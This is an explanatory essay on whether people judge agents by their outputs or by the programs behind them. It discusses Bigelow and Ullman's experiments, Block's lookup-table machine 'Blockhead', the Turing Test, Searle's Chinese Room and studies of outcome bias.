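# Intuitive behaviourism and intuitive cognitivism: do people judge an agent by its outputs or by the process behind them?

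## The question and the distinctions it turns on

Intuitive behaviourism and intuitive cognitivism are rival hypotheses about how ordinary people judge an agent. According to intuitive behaviourism, people rate an agent only by how well it performs outwardly. According to intuitive cognitivism, they also rate it by the program that produces the performance, meaning the procedure, in a machine or a mind, that turns inputs into behaviour. The psychologists Eric Bigelow and Tomer Ullman introduced these terms in a 2022 conference abstract, *People's evaluation of programs that drive agents' behavior*, and published a full set of experiments in 2025.

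Bigelow and Ullman (2025) begin *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* with a visit to an engineer's laboratory. The engineer switches on two robots, which make a sandwich in exactly the same way, and asks the visitor which is better. The only possible answer seems to be "neither" or "both". The engineer then shows the visitor the code. One robot follows an extremely long list of instructions that work only for this table, these materials and this sandwich. The other follows a shorter list that could solve a range of problems, including making this sandwich. An intuitive behaviourist would still answer "neither", but an intuitive cognitivist would now have a reason to prefer one of them.

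Intuitive cognitivists may also care a great deal about performance, and everyone will think less of a robot that drops the bread. Evidence that people value good performance therefore fits both hypotheses. When two agents perform equally well, a consistent preference for one would count against intuitive behaviourism, while indifference would count against intuitive cognitivism, provided people had seen and understood the difference between the agents' programs.

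The names come from two schools of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry, behaviourists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner took psychology to be the science of behaviour, not of the inner mind, and in the fullest version of the doctrine they traced behaviour to causes in the environment. Their approach was immensely popular from about the 1920s to the middle of the century. Cognitivists broke with them in the 1950s and explained behaviour by hypotheses about mental processes. Miller (2003), who took part in the change, recalls in *The cognitive revolution* that it brought the mind back into experimental psychology. The two schools disagreed about how scientists should explain behaviour, whereas Bigelow and Ullman ask how laypeople rate it, so a psychologist could follow Skinner in research and still think less of a pupil who had copied the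 answers.

### What "intuitive" means

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an intuitive theory as an informal and usually incomplete understanding of a domain, which people form without explicit instruction and use to make sense of why things happen. The standard example is intuitive physics. Many people reason about a moving object as if it contained a force that gradually runs down after a collision, whereas Newtonian physics explains motion by universal laws and by forces that act on the object from outside. People use intuitive physics even though it is wrong about the force, has almost no mathematics and leaves out electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. *Intuitive theories* (Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes how people use such theories of physics and psychology to predict events, explain them and work out what would have happened had things gone differently.

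Scientists and philosophers try to make their theories explicit and consistent, but people can hold intuitive theories that are neither. Many people think each species has an essence, perhaps a particular gene sequence, and also accept natural selection, which requires the members of a species to vary. According to the encyclopedia, they may not notice the conflict until someone makes them consider the two ideas together. Someone could similarly be an intuitive behaviourist about calculators and an intuitive cognitivist about schoolchildren, and might reject both labels if a researcher offered them. The choices people make between agents are therefore better evidence about either hypothesis than the doctrines they would endorse.

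Johnson and Rips, in *Predicting Behavior from the World*, use the similar term "naïve behaviorism" to mean something else, a shortcut in which an observer predicts what someone will do from cues in the environment, without representing that person's mental states. An observer who takes this shortcut might still care, when rating someone, how that person arrived at an answer.

### Same answer, different program

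"The same behaviour" can mean more than one thing, as two multiplying devices show. The first, the table, finds each answer in a lookup table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs, instead of calculating it. The list covers the products of the whole numbers from 1 to 12, which makes 144 entries. The second, the adder, follows a method that the philosopher Ned Block uses as an illustration in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. To multiply *m* by *n*, it starts from zero and adds *m* to its answer *n* times. Given 7 × 8, the adder sets its answer to 0 and a counter to 8. It then lowers the counter by one and adds 7 to the answer, repeating these two steps until the counter reaches 0 and the answer is 56.

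Both devices return 56 for 7 × 8. They have the same actual behaviour, which is what an agent does in situations where people observe it. They differ in potential behaviour, which is what an agent would do in situations where nobody has observed it. Given 13 × 14, the adder returns 182 and the table returns nothing. A teacher who hears a pupil answer "56" cannot see which program the pupil is running, and may well ask for 13 × 14 to find out. Bigelow and Ullman acknowledge that, outside experiments like theirs, people do not directly observe the program behind an agent's behaviour and presumably have to infer it before they can evaluate it.

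A longer list closes the gap between the devices. Suppose that both accept only whole numbers from 0 to 999. A table with a million entries then covers every question anyone could put to it, and it matches the adder in potential as well as actual behaviour. Only the programs still differ. (Speed is behaviour too, and the adder needs 999 rounds for some products, so suppose as well that both devices wait for the same few seconds before they display an answer. Bigelow and Ullman count the number of steps an agent takes to reach its goal as part of its outward performance.)

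Even this match depends on the limit of 999. With unlimited memory and larger registers, the adder could multiply any two whole numbers, but extra memory would not take the table past its last entry. Block makes the same point about machines that converse, and calls what a machine could do under such idealised conditions its "competence". He adds that behaviourists cannot appeal to competence, because anyone who separates an agent's method from the memory available to it is already describing what goes on inside.

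Two programs can also differ when neither is a lookup table. Block describes two multipliers that accept and return decimal numbers. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Both give the same output for every input, but Block still counts them as computationally different. Few people would probably think less of the binary multiplier because of this difference. Intuitive cognitivism therefore needs an account of which differences between programs people care about. Bigelow and Ullman propose two candidates, the length of a program and the range of problems it can solve.

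A program is distinct from the material that carries it out. Block's example is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. An engineer can build one from switches and an electromagnet. Block also draws one that uses a leashed cat, which pulls hard enough to lift a third mouse's gate only when two other mice are both in view. Both devices perform the same computation. Someone who admires a pupil for multiplying by repeated addition on paper, but not a silicon chip that follows the same steps, is reacting to something other than the program. That preference would conflict with a strict reading of intuitive behaviourism, because it depends on more than performance, but it would not support intuitive cognitivism.

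The sandwich robots resemble the adder and the 144-entry table, because the robot with the shorter code would cope with other kitchens and other sandwiches. A visitor who prefers that robot may value the code itself, or only the sandwiches it would make in future. Behaviourists in philosophy have always allowed for the second attitude. As Block points out, they define intelligence by dispositions to behave rather than by actual behaviour, since something can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it. Whether the visitor counts as an intuitive cognitivist thus depends on whether "how well an agent performs outwardly" includes performances that nobody has seen. Bigelow and Ullman blur this boundary by describing the ability to solve further problems as both a behavioural and a cognitive measure. The adder and the million-entry table make a cleaner test, since they give the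 same answers within the permitted range and a preference between them could not rest on those answers.

### How people judge, and what intelligence is

How people judge agents is a descriptive question, which psychologists can study by showing people agents and recording their choices. What makes behaviour intelligent is a normative question, because its answer sets a standard for whether those judgements are correct. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block answers the normative question by defending psychologism, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour while one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. His main example is a machine, which later writers named Blockhead, that converses sensibly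 by looking up every reply. He uses it to make a philosophical argument, not to report how people react to such a machine.

The two questions can have different answers, whichever view most people hold. If psychologists found that nearly everyone was an intuitive behaviourist, a follower of Block could reply that nearly everyone was mistaken. Block's critics could say the same if most people agreed with him. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes the lack to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes, and the popularity of Block's view has no bearing on that argument. Physicists likewise do not revise mechanics to fit the common belief that a moving object contains a force that gradually runs out.

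Intelligence is a less tidy case than force because philosophers are partly disputing what a word means, and ordinary speakers have some authority over that. Block distinguishes two kinds of definition. Any English speaker can define the word "water" as the colourless, odourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, but it took empirical investigation to establish that water is H2O. Surveys of how people judge agents are much more direct evidence about the meaning of "intelligent" than about what intelligence is. Block relies on the ordinary meaning when he answers the charge that he has merely redefined "intelligent". He replies that our ordinary concept already allows for a system's input-output capacities to mislead us. That reply would be somewhat weaker if most people judged a vast lookup table to be as intelligent as a system that worked out its replies.

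Block, however, would not let untrained observers decide whether a machine thinks. He recalls that a two-hundred-line program imitating a psychiatrist was so convincing that its inventor's secretary asked the inventor to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it absurd that the answer should depend on how gullible a machine's interrogators are.

Bigelow and Ullman frame their study as descriptive, but in places they also address the normative question. They discuss the Turing Test, which a machine passes if human judges in a text conversation cannot reliably tell it from a person. If people consider a lookup table less intelligent than a complex agent that converses in the same way, they write, then the test must be augmented to include the algorithms. That follows only if the test ought to measure what ordinary people mean by intelligence, a substantial premise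 that Turing's defenders could reject. They also suggest that, if people are intuitive cognitivists, understanding the internal workings of artificial agents might be the most effective way for people to evaluate them. The "might" is needed because people could care about programs and still misread them, or care about features that have no bearing on how well the agent will do its job.

### The verdicts an observer may give

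The descriptive question is several questions, because people judge an agent in many ways. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Plans or Outcomes*, note that people consider how intelligent, rational or attentive others might be. The five judgments that matter most for comparing outputs and programs are whether an agent is better, whether it is more intelligent, whether it deserves credit, whether it has a mind, and whether it has moral standing. The program may matter a lot for one of these judgments and hardly at all for another.

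What counts as "better" depends on the purpose. A shopkeeper who never sells more than a dozen of anything loses nothing by using the 144-entry table, and may prefer it if it is quicker. In their first maze experiment, Bigelow and Ullman asked people to choose the "better" program without further instruction, so participants had to decide on a purpose themselves.

Judging one agent "more intelligent" than another places both on a scale, but the philosophical debate uses the word in a different sense. Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, and he sets aside the comparative sense. Someone can rank the adder above the table and still hold that neither thinks.

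A further question is who deserves the credit for an answer. Whoever compiled the table had already worked out that 7 × 8 is 56, but the adder's designer may never have met 613 × 47, for which it returns 28,811. Block makes the same distinction about puns. If his conversing machine makes a clever one, a programmer thought of it beforehand and deserves the credit. A machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would show intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. Bigelow and Ullman use this reasoning to answer the objection that people who admire a clever program are really admiring the programmer. They reply that giving the programmer all the credit for what a machine with such general methods says would be like denying that the programmer is clever because evolution and education supplied the cleverness. This is a persuasive argument about who deserves the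 credit, but experiments are needed to establish whom people actually have in mind when they pick one program over another.

Having a mind involves more than solving problems well. Block distinguishes intelligence from intentionality, the property of being about something, and treats both as aspects of the mind. Words on a page are about things but have no intelligence, so an observer could attribute one of these aspects to a machine without the other. Moral standing, the status of a being whose interests count for its own sake, is a separate matter. A person may prefer the adder to the table on every ground mentioned so far without thinking that switching the adder off would wrong it.

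## Philosophers on whether behaviour is enough for intelligence

Philosophers who debate outputs and processes mostly use "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and they usually start from the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game, now known as the Turing Test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour.

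Turing did not offer the game as a definition of thought. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that Turing meant it as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* interprets him as claiming that passing would be good evidence that a machine thinks. Block's objection is much stronger against a definition of thought than against this claim about evidence.

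Stuart Shieber (2004), also a computer scientist, makes this way of judging look almost like common sense by comparing it to measuring length. You can check whether something is a metre long by seeing whether you can tell its length apart from that of an object you take to be a metre long. Likewise, you can check whether something is intelligent by comparing it with an entity you take to be intelligent. Shieber adds that the two must match in the "pertinent" properties. There is little doubt what those are for length, but a critic of the test can say that for intelligence they include how the candidate arrives at its replies.

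Other philosophers have gone further and held that behaviour settles the matter. In 1976 Michael Dummett imagined a Martian who had learned to speak a human language, and a robot that behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker. He thought we could credit either of them with implicit knowledge of how the language works as justifiably as we credit a human, even if the mechanisms inside were entirely different. Block, who quotes the passage, takes Dummett to mean that internal processing matters only so far as it affects actual and potential behaviour. On that view the adder and the million-entry table, which multiply equally well up to 999, are equally intelligent. Gilbert Ryle had given a more general reason in 1949. He wrote that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, we are inquiring into capacities, skills and habits, not causes, just as calling a glass brittle says only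 that it breaks easily.

Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Their critics describe a creature that looks and acts like a person but has a crowd of tiny operators inside, who together simulate a person's functional organisation. The critics think this creature clearly has no mind. Block reports that functionalists often reply that if their best friend and most valuable colleague turned out to be such a creature, they should not think him any less intelligent, because inner differences that never affect what he does or would do are irrelevant. This reply is appealing, but it relies on a principle about behaviour that functionalists do not need. They could say instead that the operators reproduce the causal organisation of a mind, so the colleague's processing is of the right kind. Block's argument threatens the appeal to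 behaviour but not the appeal to causal organisation.

### How Block strengthens the behavioural view

Block thinks the usual arguments against behaviourism miss its best account of intelligence, so he constructs that account before attacking it. He begins with the crudest version, which defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. This definition treats the test as an infallible measure, so it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had merely blown a fuse.

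He therefore replaces passing the test with a disposition to pass it, so a single failure or lucky success is only evidence of whether a machine has that disposition. The result still depends on the judge. A sharp judge might spot a genuinely intelligent machine by its "machinish" style, and a credulous one might fall for a mindless program, as people did for the imitation psychiatrist. Asking the judge which respondents are intelligent would not help, because the definition of intelligence would then depend on judgements of intelligence.

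So Block removes the judge from the definition. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a behaviourist can define a "sensible" reply without relying on the notion of intelligence, though he doubts this and calls granting it an enormous concession. Conversational intelligence then becomes the disposition to produce a sensible sequence of replies to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition includes potential behaviour, since the system must be ready for questions that no judge has thought to ask.

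Three standard objections to behaviourism now apply. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that a person's dispositions depend on her other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if she knows what it is and does not mind, for example, owing the giver a favour, so behaviour alone cannot define the desire. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and the same reasoning allows for people who pretend perfectly to be in pain. Finally, paralysed people can be in pain without any tendency to wince.

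These objections work well against behavioural definitions of pain. Against the behavioural definition of intelligence, they show only that something can be intelligent without being disposed to reply sensibly. An intelligent machine might, for example, keep quiet because it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. It is much harder to construct a case in which something is disposed to reply sensibly but is not intelligent. A person who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to require intelligence.

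Block's last revision also handles the quiet machine, by replacing the disposition with a capacity. A disposition is roughly a long list of conditionals of the form "given input *i*, the system emits output *o*". A capacity adds an internal condition: "given internal state *s* and input *i*, the system emits output *o*", where *s* might include working vocal organs and a motive to answer. A paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, has the capacity without using it. Block calls this version the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. A strict behaviourist might object that mentioning internal states concedes too much, but Block accepts the concession because he intends to show that even this version fails.

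### The table machine

Block's counterexample is Blockhead, a machine that looks up every reply. A person could type only a finite number of sequences of sentences in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. Some of these sequences read as conversations in which the second party always says something sensible. A very large and clever team could in principle write all of those down, given enough time and money. Block suggests that the team might keep the replies consistent by imitating his Aunt Bertha.

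The machine can then be very simple. Suppose the judge asks whether it likes tea. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with that question, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps that it takes tea only with milk. The judge asks why. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and repeats this until the hour is up. A more compact version stores a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark, so shared openings are not repeated. McDermott points out that either version must store pauses as well. If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, a real aunt would probably take longer over the division, and the judge would notice if the machine did not.

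By the neo-Turing definition this machine is intelligent, because it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types during the hour. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, and psychologism is correct that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Blockhead is also the perfect pretender that had seemed impossible. It can keep up the pretence without intelligence because other people have done the thinking in advance.

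Block admits that he has not quite shown what he promised, since a machine that always replies sensibly may still not reply as any real person would. He thinks the programmers could fix this by using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to determine exactly what she would say. He also thinks the argument extends beyond typed conversation. An intelligent Martian could have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots, and only finitely many sequences of such pictures are possible in a given time, so a large enough table could in principle control a whole robot. McDermott is wary of this extension because the robot's table would have to anticipate everything that might happen nearby, from a passing jet to a game of ping-pong. Its makers might end up listing the possible positions and momenta of every atom within a light-hour.

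### Whose intelligence the machine displays

Block credits Blockhead's programmers with all the intelligence it exhibits, as he does with the clever pun. He considers the objection that the same could be said of any machine people have built, and replies that a machine with general methods of learning would have achievements of its own. McDermott agrees that being designed does not limit a machine to repeating what its designers had in mind. A game-playing program, for example, may find a forced win that its programmer could never have seen.

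Block supports the point with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, but nobody who learns the method will still treat them as evidence that he is brilliant. A two-way radio, like Blockhead, emits sensible replies, but only because an intelligent person at the other end hears the questions. Blockhead's programmers never hear the questions, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine. This makes Blockhead, unlike the radio, a counterexample to the neo-Turing definition.

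In a footnote, Block considers a table that nobody wrote and that came together by cosmic accident. He thinks this machine would be just as unintelligent as Blockhead, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Blockhead therefore seems intelligent because of its programmers' cleverness, even though its processing is too simple for it to be intelligent. Someone who judges Blockhead unintelligent might do so because of this simplicity or because its cleverness came from its programmers. Only the first reason, which is Block's own, also applies to the accidental table.

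He cannot say precisely what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. But he argues that a counterexample does not need a theory behind it. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, a critic could reject the definition without being able to say what life is.

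### The charge of chauvinism

Block suspects that many philosophers reject psychologism because it sounds like prejudice against minds unlike ours. He imagines Martians who behave just as humans do, trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian and human minds work very differently, as if their designers had made a long series of different engineering choices. For example, one designer could build a machine that draws inferences from English sentences using rules that apply directly to English. Another could have the machine first translate each sentence into an artificial language, which simplifies the rules but adds a translation step.

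Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such differences that the Martians were not intelligent. Psychologism does not imply this, because it only rules out at least one way of producing the behaviour and allows any number of others. Martians differ from humans in the way the binary multiplier differs from the decimal one, and Blockhead differs from a person in the way the lookup table differs from the adder.

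Block is not sure what he would say if humans turned out to process information as Blockhead does. On some theories, "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do, so he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist must grant that God would then exist, but he can remain an atheist. Block can likewise deny that Blockhead is intelligent if he adds the empirical claim that people do not think by looking up stored conversations. He considers the evidence for that claim overwhelming.

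### The size of the table

If ten words would be admissible at each place in a 100-word conversation, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, and each further word multiplies the number by ten. At 200 words a minute, such a conversation lasts half a minute. For an hour-long test, Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of those make sense, a figure Block calls utterly arbitrary, and the test contains a hundred such sentences, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

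McDermott's estimate is even larger. He allows the judge up to 500 characters a turn, using mainly the 10,000 most common words, and calculates that a single turn has about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres). He puts the whole tree for fifty exchanges at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, although multiplying his figures gives more than 10¹⁸³⁰⁰.

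Block replies that his argument requires the machine to be logically possible, not feasible. The neo-Turing conception is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single conceivable exception refutes it. He also speculates that the machine may be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit into a space the size of a human head. A smaller vocabulary and some conversational tricks might also make the table small enough, if the machine only had to match an ordinary, inattentive human talker. McDermott rejects the appeal to tricks. He says that nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking the table significantly without doing serious research on AI and language, and that a program embodying such research could hardly serve as an example of a trivial one.

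Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses the size of the table to calculate how long the machine could keep up a conversation. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information (a choice among 32 equally likely words), so speech carries about 16.67 bits a second. The number of possible conversations lasting *t* seconds is then 2 to the power of 16.67*t*, and each extra second makes the table about 100,000 times longer. Shieber generously lets the machine store one bit in every Planck-sized volume of the universe, or about 2⁶¹⁰ bits in total. The machine would run out of stored conversations after 610/16.67 = 36.6 seconds. In a universe ten times older, it would last 37.2 seconds.

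Most of this storage would be useless, because signals from it could not reach the judge before the test ended. When Shieber accounts for the speed of light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds and no longer depends on the age of the universe. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre could keep up for 5.6 seconds of the test. Shieber writes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

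These figures do not affect Block's logical point. If someone defines "intelligent" as "able to reply sensibly", one conceivable exception refutes the definition, whether or not it is physically possible. But the figures matter a great deal if the test is treated as a source of evidence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, hold that Turing claimed only that in the actual world, where there is no Blockhead, whatever does well in the game thinks. On Shieber's assumptions, anyone who converses with a machine for an hour can be sure that it is not reading from a complete list, but the calculation does not rule out other kinds of unintelligent program. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) calls philosophers' low opinion of the test well founded, while trying to reconcile it with the opposite attitude.

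### Defending behaviour, or the table

Daniel Dennett proposed changing the definition of intelligence to address the size problem in his response to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference. Under the new definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential search, in which each further step multiplies the resources the system needs. Dennett told Block that he accepted this definition. It excludes Blockhead by placing a condition on internal processing, and Block points out that anyone who adopts it has therefore accepted psychologism. David Dowe and Alan Hájek similarly require a program that takes the test to be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Program length is also one of the two features that Bigelow and Ullman expect ordinary people to care about.

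Block also thinks the amendment fails on its own terms. If "averts" means "postpones for long enough", some variant of the table machine may qualify. If it means "avoids altogether", humans may not qualify, since our own methods may only postpone the explosion. He then describes a machine that easily meets the condition. It works out what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It can continue for a decade with the same apparatus because it solves the same equations over and over. Block considers this machine "arguably" unintelligent but admits he has no space to make the full case. Someone who is sure that a list of stored conversations is unintelligent could still be unsure about a particle-by-particle simulation of a person.

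McDermott disputes the claim, granted by most of Block's critics, that the table machine is unintelligent. He asks us to allow that cognitive scientists may one day have a computational model of Aunt Bertha's mind that explains everything except perhaps what her experiences feel like. In an hour the model can pass through only a finite number of states, so a program could work out which state and which reply would follow each possible remark, and set out the results as a tree. That tree would be Blockhead's table, produced without a team of writers having to imagine the conversations. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the model, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan, and concludes that we should attribute to the table whatever mental states we attribute to the model.

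This argument assumes that optimisation preserves intelligence as well as replies. Someone could run the adder on every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and print the results as the million-entry table. Addition would have produced every answer, but looking one up would involve no addition. Block can likewise say that optimising the aunt keeps her replies but discards the processing, which he thinks is what matters. McDermott would answer that people wrongly compare a human being with the small lookup routine alone and forget about the table. He concludes only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. He also concedes that a program that passed the test would be unintelligent if every computational model of the mind were bound to fall short.

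*Behaviorism and psychologism* faults Blockhead's linguistic behaviour. To support this objection, a critic must show that the machine behaves differently from a person. Its typed replies don't differ from a person's, so the critic needs a wider notion of behaviour that includes what speakers do with words away from the keyboard. However, Block designed his table-driven robot to match a person there too.

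The philosopher Constant Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, widens the notion of behaviour in another way. He accepts that a lookup robot could give all the right answers, even to questions about other people's false beliefs, and still be unable to genuinely communicate. But he thinks finer tests could expose it by examining what happens between the incoming sounds and the outgoing words, including response times and the activity of brains or artificial networks. Bonard calls these tests behavioural, but says his method is not behaviourist because it aims to reveal the inner processes. His disagreement with Block is therefore largely about how much observers can learn about those processes.

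### How Searle's Chinese Room differs

John Searle published a similar thought experiment in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, identifies the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers that look just like a native speaker's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the core of his argument is that running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese, because he could run it without understanding a word.

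Blockhead runs a very crude program, and Block allows that a richer one might make a machine intelligent. Searle says that the program's details are irrelevant, since in the Chinese room he could be following any rules at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the Chinese room as an attack on both behaviourism and functionalism, because it implies that neither the right behaviour nor the right procedure is enough for understanding. Searle thinks that minds depend on the causal powers of brains. If two machines conversed equally well, a follower of Block could inspect their programs and conclude that only one was intelligent, but a follower of Searle would not expect to find such a difference, because Searle thinks no program could give either machine any understanding.

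Defenders of AI often reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Block takes a more moderate position than Searle. He maintains that some systems run by symbol-shuffling operators are intelligent, namely those in which the causal relations between states mirror those between our own mental states.

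### Reactions to the thought experiments

Block's and Searle's arguments both depend at some point on how people react to a story. McDermott says that almost everyone who hears about the table machine agrees that it is unintelligent, and he quotes several writers who take this for granted. In their textbook, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson report the "clearest intuition" that such a machine completely lacks intelligence and understanding. But McDermott is giving his impression rather than survey results, and the people he quotes work on minds or machines professionally, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. Even specialists disagree about Searle's Chinese Room. The Internet Encyclopedia calls the debate inconclusive, with one side finding the argument obviously right and the other dismissing it as a diatribe.

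The way a thought experiment is described can also change people's intuitions about it. Block had argued that a robot controlled by an army of people would lack a mind. William Lycan replied that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that they could add up to an experience. Block concedes that this alters one's intuitions, and warns against relying on an intuition without examining its source. He believes the intuition that Blockhead is not intelligent comes from the extreme simplicity of its information processing. McDermott suspects that people are attending to the lookup routine and overlooking the table. If Block is right, emphasising the size of the table should change people's judgements little, whereas if McDermott is right, it should make them noticeably more willing to call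 the machine intelligent.

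## The view that people judge by outputs

People can see the results of most agents they have to judge, but not the programs behind those results. A patient, for example, can find out whether an operation worked but cannot inspect the surgeon's reasoning. If better programs usually produce better results, someone who judges by results will usually be right, without having to work out what goes on inside the agent. This is the simplest reason to expect people to be intuitive behaviourists.

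Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain when it is reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. A surgeon may know things about a patient that an observer doesn't, and the outcome gives the observer a clue to them, since an operation that succeeded probably had better odds than one that failed. Observers who know only the outcome can reasonably suspect that bad decisions led to a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. But once an observer knows everything the decision maker knew, the outcome adds no information about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey call judging by outcomes a "generally useful heuristic", and they suspected that people would also use it where it does not apply.

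Laypeople seem to judge algorithms by results too. According to *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025), they tend to go by how often an algorithm's predictions are nearly perfect, whereas experts typically average its errors. Suppose one weather program is exactly right on three days and off by 12 degrees on the fourth, while another is off by 3 degrees every day. Both have an average error of 3 degrees, but a layperson would probably prefer the first. Both groups are scoring outputs, which doesn't require knowing how the programs work, though they might still care if someone told them.

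How much one result should count depends on how consistent the agent is. The University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) describes six studies in which people expected AI systems to perform more consistently than humans, so the same improvement or decline changed their impressions of an AI more than of a person. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave people equal information about variability. An intuitive behaviourist can accept the finding, because variability is a feature of performance over many occasions. However, people's expectations about variability may come from beliefs about how machines work.

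### Expecting ignorant people to choose well

If people rely on visible facts this heavily, they might do so even when an agent's beliefs point to a different conclusion. Johnson and Rips tested this in three experiments, published in 2014, that compared agents who knew how good their options were with agents who did not. An observer who reasons correctly about beliefs should expect a knowledgeable agent to favour the better options and an ignorant agent to be equally likely to choose any of them.

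In Experiment 1, participants read about people such as Jill, who wants her hair to smell of apples and is choosing between three shampoos with a 70%, 50% and 30% chance of producing the smell. Some participants read that Jill knew these figures, and others that she wrongly believed all three shampoos had a 70% chance. Jill then chose one, and it worked. People tend to ask for explanations of things they did not expect, so participants rated from 0 to 10 how much her choice needed explaining. Johnson and Rips recruited 100 people online and analysed the responses of 84, after excluding those who failed too many questions about the stories, including what the agent knew.

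When Jill knew the odds, participants thought the middle shampoo needed more explanation than the best one (*d* = 0.77) and the worst needed more than the middle one (*d* = 0.62). Here *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When Jill thought the shampoos were equally good, participants still thought the middle one needed more explanation than the best (*d* = 0.52), even though none of her choices should have been more surprising than another. The difference between the middle and the worst was smaller and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.28).

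In Experiment 2, participants predicted the agent's choice directly. Angie wants her shrub to have red flowers and can choose between fertilisers with a 70%, 50% and 10% chance of success. The ignorant agent now had no beliefs about the odds, rather than false ones. The 97 participants in the analysis thought an ignorant Angie was more likely to choose the best fertiliser than the middle one (*d* = 0.43), but they saw no reliable difference between the middle and the worst (*d* = 0.14), despite the 40-point difference in their chances of success. When Angie knew the odds, the corresponding effect sizes were 2.06 and 1.20.

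The obvious alternative explanation is the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they imagine someone else's point of view. Participants knew which fertiliser was best and may have assumed that Angie did too. Johnson and Rips reply that participants would then have expected her to prefer the middle fertiliser to the worst one, as they did when she knew the odds. Instead, they seemed to distinguish only between the best option and the others. An observer would do this by asking only which action would achieve the goal most efficiently, without considering Angie's beliefs. Infants seem to expect efficient action before they can represent beliefs, and Johnson and Rips suggest that adults keep this older system alongside the one they use to reason about minds.

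Their reply depends heavily on their failure to find a difference between the middle and worst choices for ignorant agents. If participants had credited ignorant agents with a little of their own knowledge, every gap would have shrunk. In Experiment 2, the gap between the best and middle choices was about a fifth as large for ignorant agents as for knowledgeable ones. Shrinking the gap between the middle and worst choices by the same proportion gives a *d* of about 0.25, which an experiment with 47 people in the ignorant group would miss more often than not. *Behaviorist Thinking in Judgments of Wrongness, Punishment, and Blame* reports three further experiments that make it less likely that a real difference was missed by chance. In these, people held ignorant agents accountable for the quality of moral choices. They gave more praise for the best choice than for inferior ones, but thought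 a very poor choice no worse than a slightly poor one.

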